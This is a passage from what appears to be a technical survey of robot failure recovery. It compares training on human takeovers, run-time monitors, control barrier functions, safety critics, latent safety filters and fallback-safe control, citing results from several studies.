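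CARE's full system, which also monitors the task as it runs, raised $\pi_0$'s average success on four real two-arm tasks from 30.8% to 50.0%, with 100 trials per task. FailSafe, an earlier recovery method, reached 36.3%.

### Effects on normal performance

A policy can become better at recovering and worse at the ordinary task. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *FailPoint-X*. They collected 629 natural failures of one $\pi_{0.5}$ policy on ten kinds of simulated task, each with up to five levels of difficulty. For 240 of these failures, a person took over from ten different moments around the point where things went wrong, producing 2,400 successful recoveries. The team set aside another 384 failures for testing.

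They then trained copies of the policy on different data, each for the same number of updates. The recovery figures cover the three easier levels, and the figures for normal starts cover all five. Each run had a limit of 1,200 steps, or one minute. The last column uses a stricter limit, 10% longer than the average demonstration.

| Further training | Recovery from failures | Success from normal starts | Normal starts, stricter limit |
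|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Takeovers | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Takeovers and demonstrations equally | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |
| Takeovers and failed runs, weighted by estimated value | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

Training on takeovers raised recovery by 29.4 percentage points compared with further training on demonstrations (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 44.7), so continued training alone can't explain the gain. Adding failed runs to the training raised recovery by only another 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

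After training on takeovers alone, the policy did much worse from normal starts, partly because it moved more slowly. The operator's input device produced slower commands than those in the original demonstrations, and the policy copied them. Of the 61 normal runs that succeeded, 59 finished too late for the stricter time limit. Mixing in demonstrations halved the drop in success rate under the one-minute limit but hardly reduced it under the stricter one.

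More generally, corrections and demonstrations can give conflicting labels for similar images. Suppose nine demonstrations near the cup move the gripper 2 mm to the left and one correction moves it 8 mm to the right. A policy trained with squared error learns the average, which is 1 mm to the left. That is only half the movement in the demonstrations, so the policy may miss a grasp that requires precision. A diffusion policy can represent both movements, but it may produce the wrong one unless something in the image distinguishes the two situations.

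In EgoRecovery, normal performance improved when the team added recovery examples, probably in part because training always included successful robot demonstrations. The gate also helped keep corrections out of ordinary movements. When the team forced it to stay open, success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70%.

In FailPoint-X, people spent 14 hours actively controlling the robot and 5.4 hours marking failures, not counting other collection time. The team didn't test whether spending the same hours on new demonstrations would have worked as well. The benefit varied widely between tasks. With further training on demonstrations, the recovery rate was 13% both for standing two books upright and for putting a bottle in a rack and closing a drawer. With recovery examples, it was 86% for the books and 11% for the bottle. On a harder version of the bottle task, even the person controlling the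 robot ran out of time twice, and the team stopped collecting data.

### Combining examples with recovery at run time

Extra examples and a run-time recovery system can each supply something the other lacks. CARE's monitor checks the positions of the gripper, object and target at moments such as a grasp or release. If something is wrong, it replaces the policy's instruction with one to adjust the movement or repeat the stage. The same policy carries out every instruction. Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor and the corrective examples separately on five simulated tasks, always with the same total amount of training data:

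| Version | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| Monitor only | 35.8% | 13.8% |
| Corrective examples only | 40.8% | 20.8% |
| Both | 54.8% | 31.6% |

For both policies, combining the monitor with the examples produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. With $\pi_0$, the clearest case was lifting a pot, where success rose from 57% to 58% with the monitor alone, 62% with the examples alone and 91% with both. An instruction from the monitor to grasp again is of little use if the policy has never learned how. Even after learning this, the policy may carry on with the original instruction if it receives no signal that the grasp failed.

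The combination helped less with serious failures, such as tipped objects or occupied targets. In a separate test where every version had corrective examples, the monitor raised $\pi_0$'s recovery rate from 38.8% to 57.2% on simple failures, but only from 15.8% to 21.2% on serious ones.

CARE's monitor doesn't steer the robot back towards its training data, so these results are only indirect evidence for combining recovery examples with the recovery policies described earlier. Gao and colleagues used OCR's recoveries as training examples, but tested the retrained policy without OCR.

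Recovery examples and a separate recovery policy suit different deviations. If someone pushes an empty arm 30 cm away from its usual path, a single rule for returning can cover every direction, whereas examples would have to cover each region separately. If a drawer has closed, moving the arm back doesn't reopen it, so the task policy needs an example of opening it from there. Examples can also make returning easier. If they teach the task policy to work anywhere within 5 cm of the usual path, the recovery policy only has to bring the arm within that distance.

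Many recovery examples begin with a failure, so they cause the same problem for a density estimate as mistakes left in the demonstrations. A system that moves the robot toward higher density could compute the direction from successful demonstrations alone and use the recovery examples only to decide when the policy can take over.

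## Why a familiar state is not always a safe one

A familiar state isn't necessarily safe, although recovery methods return a robot to familiar states partly in the hope that it will do less damage there. Control engineers call a state safe if the robot can still avoid harm from there, now and later. This depends on what counts as harm and what the motors can do, and a density estimate includes neither.

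Suppose a person puts a hand between the gripper and the cup. The gripper and cup are where they were in the demonstrations, so a density estimate based only on their positions doesn't change, but the usual next movement would now hit the hand. A novelty score computed from the whole image may rise, but a new tablecloth may raise it just as much.

An unfamiliar state can also be harmless. When an arm is motionless above an empty corner of the table that no demonstration visited, moving it back may be riskier than leaving it there.

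### Harm on the way back

A robot's path back to a familiar state starts outside the training data, so the demonstrations provide no evidence that the path is clear. Following a density gradient toward familiar states may drive the arm into a pot, and even retracing the arm's recent path is safe only if nothing has moved into it since.

The arm can also apply too much force. Suppose the gripper has caught under a drawer handle, and the recovery policy raises the arm's target position by 5 cm per second. If the low-level controller pulls with 10 newtons for every centimetre between the target and the actual position, the force reaches 100 newtons after two seconds, about the weight of a 10 kg bag. A force limit would prevent this, but someone has to add one, because the density contains no information about force.

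Carrying an object creates another risk. If the robot drifts while holding a cup, the nearest dense region of the training data may come from the approach stage, when the demonstrators' grippers were open. The recovery policy moves the arm there, and the base policy may then open the gripper and drop the cup from 20 cm above the table.

### Control barrier functions

The control barrier function is a standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe set that someone has specified. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, presents it as the counterpart of the Lyapunov function, which is used to show that a system settles at a resting point.

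A control barrier function $B$ gives every state $x$ a number, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In every safe state, at least one available command $u$ must satisfy

$$\dot B(x,u)\ge-\alpha B(x),$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of $\alpha B$.) The value may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it nears zero. If $B$ starts at 1 and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, $B$ is still at least 0.37 after one second and never becomes negative.

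Take a robot driving towards a wall at speed $v$, with distance $d$ left and a maximum braking rate of $b$. The distance itself is a poor choice for $B$, because a robot very close to the wall has a positive distance even when it can no longer stop. Subtracting the stopping distance fixes this:

$$B=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If $u$ is the robot's acceleration, the inequality becomes

$$u\le b\left(\frac{\alpha B}{v}-1\right).$$

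At 1 metre per second, with $b$ at 2 m/s² and $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the stopping distance is 0.25 metres and the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | $B$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 m | 2.0 | 2 m/s² |
| 1.25 m | 1.0 | 0 (hold the speed) |
| 0.45 m | 0.2 | −1.6 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |
| 0.15 m | −0.1 | −2.2 m/s², more than the brakes can do |

A *safety filter* uses the inequality to correct another policy's commands. At each moment, it replaces the policy's command with the closest one the inequality permits. If the robot is 0.45 metres from the wall and the policy's command would hold its speed, the filter brakes at 1.6 m/s² instead.

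The last row shows why a familiar image can be misleading. If the demonstrators often parked 15 cm from the wall, a single photograph taken there looks normal. But a robot moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second at that distance will hit it at about 0.6 metres per second, whatever it does.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the robot is. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², a robot that starts full braking at 0.25 metres hits the wall at 0.5 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to cover disturbances to the dynamics. Sun and Song's Latent Policy Barrier borrows the idea of a barrier but doesn't enforce this inequality, so it has no such guarantee.

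### Using the data region as the safe set

A barrier function needs a safe set, which is hard to specify for camera images. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda and colleagues use the region covered by safe demonstrations as the safe set. They train three models: a network that compresses images into a short code $x$, a dynamics model for $x$, and a barrier network $B$.

The barrier network learns from three penalties, added together with adjustable weights:

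$$[\epsilon-B(x^+)]_+\;+\;[\epsilon+B(x^-)]_+\;+\;[\epsilon-\dot B(x^+,u^+)-\alpha B(x^+)]_+ .$$

Here $x^+$ and $u^+$ are a demonstrated state and action, $x^-$ is a contrasting state, $\epsilon$ is a small margin that can differ between the terms, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The penalties push $B$ to be positive in demonstrated states and negative in contrasting ones, and to satisfy the barrier inequality for demonstrated actions.

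The demonstrations contain no accidents, so the method generates its own examples of unsafe states. It picks actions that a cloned policy rates as unlikely, uses the dynamics model to predict the state one step after each action, and labels that state unsafe. The label therefore covers whatever follows an action a demonstrator probably wouldn't take, including many harmless states.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot crossing a room with an obstacle in the middle, and on a simulated car in a corridor with four corners. The controllers they filtered ignored obstacles. The robot's controller headed straight for its goal, and the car's drove forward at 3.5 metres per second. The table gives the share of time in collision, which for the room includes time outside its limits. For the two simpler filters, it shows the best result from three thresholds on each task.

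| Filter | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Density of the demonstrated actions | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The barrier also interfered less than the density filter at these settings. Each figure comes from 20 simulations. The corridor simulations lasted 50 seconds each, so 1.6% still means an average of about 0.8 seconds per run against a wall.

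After the substitution, the filter has no formal guarantee. Training enforces the conditions only at a finite number of points, and Castañeda and colleagues state that the filter does not assure that the robot will stay in-distribution. Even a perfect version would guarantee only that the robot stays near the demonstrations. That would not be enough to keep it safe, because some states in that region stop being safe when a person reaches in while the robot is running.

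The tests couldn't reveal this problem because the walls and obstacle never moved. Almost everything the demonstrators had avoided was a real hazard, and the paper uses collisions to measure how far the robot has strayed from the data. The demonstrations also had to exclude states from which a crash was already unavoidable, such as the one 15 cm from the wall.

### Learning from violations

Another approach is to show the robot what harm looks like. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a *safety critic* on recordings that include violations, such as hitting an obstacle. It estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

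$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. While a task policy learns by trial and error, the critic checks each action it proposes. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to reduce the risk, acts instead. Here recovery means moving away from predicted harm, whether or not the robot ends up somewhere familiar.

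The discount determines how early the warning comes. For one navigation task, the discount $\gamma$ was 0.8 and the risk threshold was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which triggers recovery. At six steps the risk is 0.26, which is too low to trigger it. With the settings used for the seven main tasks, the same calculation gives two to eight steps of warning.

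Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five earlier safe reinforcement learning methods on six simulated tasks, including lifting one block without toppling its neighbours. They report that the ratio of successes to violations during learning was 2 to 20 times as high as with the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles, the ratio was three times as high, with three runs per method.

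In the block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of the remaining violations. The critic had detected the danger, but the robot couldn't escape it, perhaps because the warning came too late. When another arm moved through the workspace, this share fell to 27% or 55%, depending on the version of the recovery policy. On the surgical robot it was zero, so recovery had not started when the violations happened.

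This approach needs examples of violations to learn from. For the surgical robot, the team got them by steering the tool towards obstacles on purpose, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps were violations. A team can't do the same when the violation is a collision with a person.

### Treating model uncertainty as a hazard

*Latent safety filters* also learn from labelled failures, but predict them with a world model, which combines an image encoder with a dynamics model for its code $z$. A classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative for failures, such as a toppled block. Ignoring the discount used in training, the filter's value function is

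$$V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next code. It gives the worst moment on the best available future, much like Kang and colleagues' Lyapunov density models, with failure in place of low density. If a proposed action leads to a value near or below zero, a fallback policy acts instead.

The filter can fail because its model is wrong in unfamiliar places. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car entering a forbidden area that is missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter lets it drive in.

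Their remedy is to count uncertain predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next code, and their disagreement, with ordinary randomness subtracted, gives an uncertainty $u$. The classifier's output becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon_u-u)\},$$

which is negative if the model predicts a known failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon_u$. The constant $\kappa$ only sets the scale. Conformal calibration on held-out runs sets the threshold.

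A robot's uncertainty estimate has to depend on the action as well as the state, because its model can wrongly predict that an action leads to a familiar state. In a test where the car's training data contained no failures, a filter based on the density of predicted states detected only 56% of the unsafe states. A filter based on disagreement about each transition detected 95%, but only 43% when its threshold was raised by 0.3.

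Seo and colleagues then simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They tested each filter from 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
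| Known failures and model uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The method in the third row relies on something close to the assumption behind many recovery methods, that whatever is missing from successful demonstrations is dangerous. It helped about as much as learning the known failures. Using both prevented more failures, but the arm still toppled the stack or failed in some other way in a fifth of its runs. A version that didn't subtract ordinary randomness failed slightly less often (18% of runs) but ran out of time in 28% of runs.

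In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the team replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The filter that accounted for model uncertainty prevented more collapses than the filter that did not. The method assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears, so it does not cover the hand over the table. The calibration limits false alarms on familiar transitions but does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

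Later filters address parts of this. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is in use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the camera then shows, and makes the filter more cautious when the errors grow. A more basic limit, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, is that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps, so a proof about the code does not automatically hold for the real robot. If the encoder discards the hand, for example, a value function computed from the code cannot protect it.

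### Return, fall back, stop or ask

A robot has to do something even when its monitor raises an alarm, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Their examples are a delivery drone, which might land or keep flying with reduced abilities, and a household arm, which might decline to pick up an object it doesn't know. Returning to the data is one option among several:

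| Response | What it needs | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return to familiar states | A safe path, and a base policy that works at the end of it | The hazard is on the path or in the familiar region |
| Go to a verified safe state | A safe state within reach, and a controller that doesn't rely on whatever has failed | The model or the remaining sensors are wrong |
| Stop | A state that stays safe when the robot is still | The robot is flying, balancing or pressing on someone |
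| Ask a person | Someone available, and a safe way to wait | The answer comes too late or is wrong |

Stopping works for a slow arm that is bolted to a table and has a firm grip. But a drone that switches off its motors falls, and a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may topple. Even an arm can stop too late to save what it is carrying.

A robot that asks a person for help still has to do something until the answer comes. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. But if the robot makes ten decisions a second, a warning of two to eight steps gives the supervisor less than a second to respond.

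A robot must have a verified safe state within reach before anything goes wrong. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) ensure this by having the robot make two plans at every step, one to do the task and a fallback to reach a *recovery set*, a set of safe states in which it can remain using only the sensors that still work. Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the camera's position estimate fails at the next step, the robot can follow the fallback plan it already has.

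In one simulation, a drone has to cross a busy road. If its vision fails, it can still measure its tilt and velocity but not its position, and wind can push it at about 0.33 metres per second. It could drift more than 3 metres in ten seconds of hovering, so it has to land somewhere other than the road. At first, the drone stays within reach of a landing place on the near side. It slows down and crosses only when it has found a plan that reaches the far side. A comparison drone that looked for a landing place only after its vision failed came down on the road. In another simulation, the drone was already landing when its vision failed, and the safe fallback was to climb away.

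Most detectors of unfamiliar states set their thresholds on successful runs, but Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone calibrate theirs on runs in which the vision system failed. If $N$ such runs are available, the chance of missing a new fault is at most

$$\delta+\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance. With 49 faulty runs and $\delta=0.08$, this is 10%. Because the fallback plan is safe whenever the alarm comes in time, the same figure limits the chance of any safety violation in the whole run.

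One study tested a braking fallback on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The aircraft's vision network was trained only on data from clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. When triggered, the fallback braked the aircraft to a halt. In 900 tests after 100 calibration runs, with a 10% limit on risk, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback would have failed without it.

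The vision network had not been trained on the bad weather, but the alarm had been calibrated on runs with the same mix of weather. If the mix changes, the bound weakens by an amount that is hard to calculate. The bound also requires an accurate model of the robot, known limits on disturbances and reliable backup sensors. After an alarm the aircraft never returns to normal operation, whereas a recovery policy is meant to return control to the base policy, which can then fail again.

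### What a safety argument would have to show

A safety argument for a recovery policy would start by defining harm, including hazards that were absent from the demonstrations. Most recovery experiments measure whether the robot finishes the task, and some also count one kind of harm, such as the screwdriver drops in GUARD's tests. Task success is a poor measure of safety, since a robot can knock over a glass and still finish the task. Oopsieverse, a 2026 benchmark cited in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), simulates damage during manipulation, which could make such harm easier to measure.

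The argument would then need evidence that the alarm comes while a safe recovery is still possible. Detection accuracy for whole runs doesn't provide that evidence, though for their carrying task, Shangguan and colleagues directly measured whether the alarm came in time.

A safe recovery also requires every state on the way back to be safe, even with disturbances and model errors. Fallback-safe control guarantees this under its assumptions. Papers on policies that return to the training data mostly report how the run ended, and none seems to include measurements of contact forces during the return or tests with a person in the arm's way.

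Once the robot has returned to a familiar state, the base policy must be safe there as well as competent. Experiments test competence fairly well, since a run succeeds only if the base policy can finish the task from where recovery left it. They test safety less well, because they usually use the same objects and surroundings as in training, where new hazards are unlikely. The case for returning to a familiar state also depends on having a response for when the return fails, such as a limit on the number of attempts followed by a safe stop. Backtrack limits its retreats but lets the policy continue after reaching the limit.

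Finally, measuring rare harm takes far more testing than measuring ordinary failure. If a robot completes 20 recoveries without causing harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless recoveries in a row, all under the conditions in which the robot will work.
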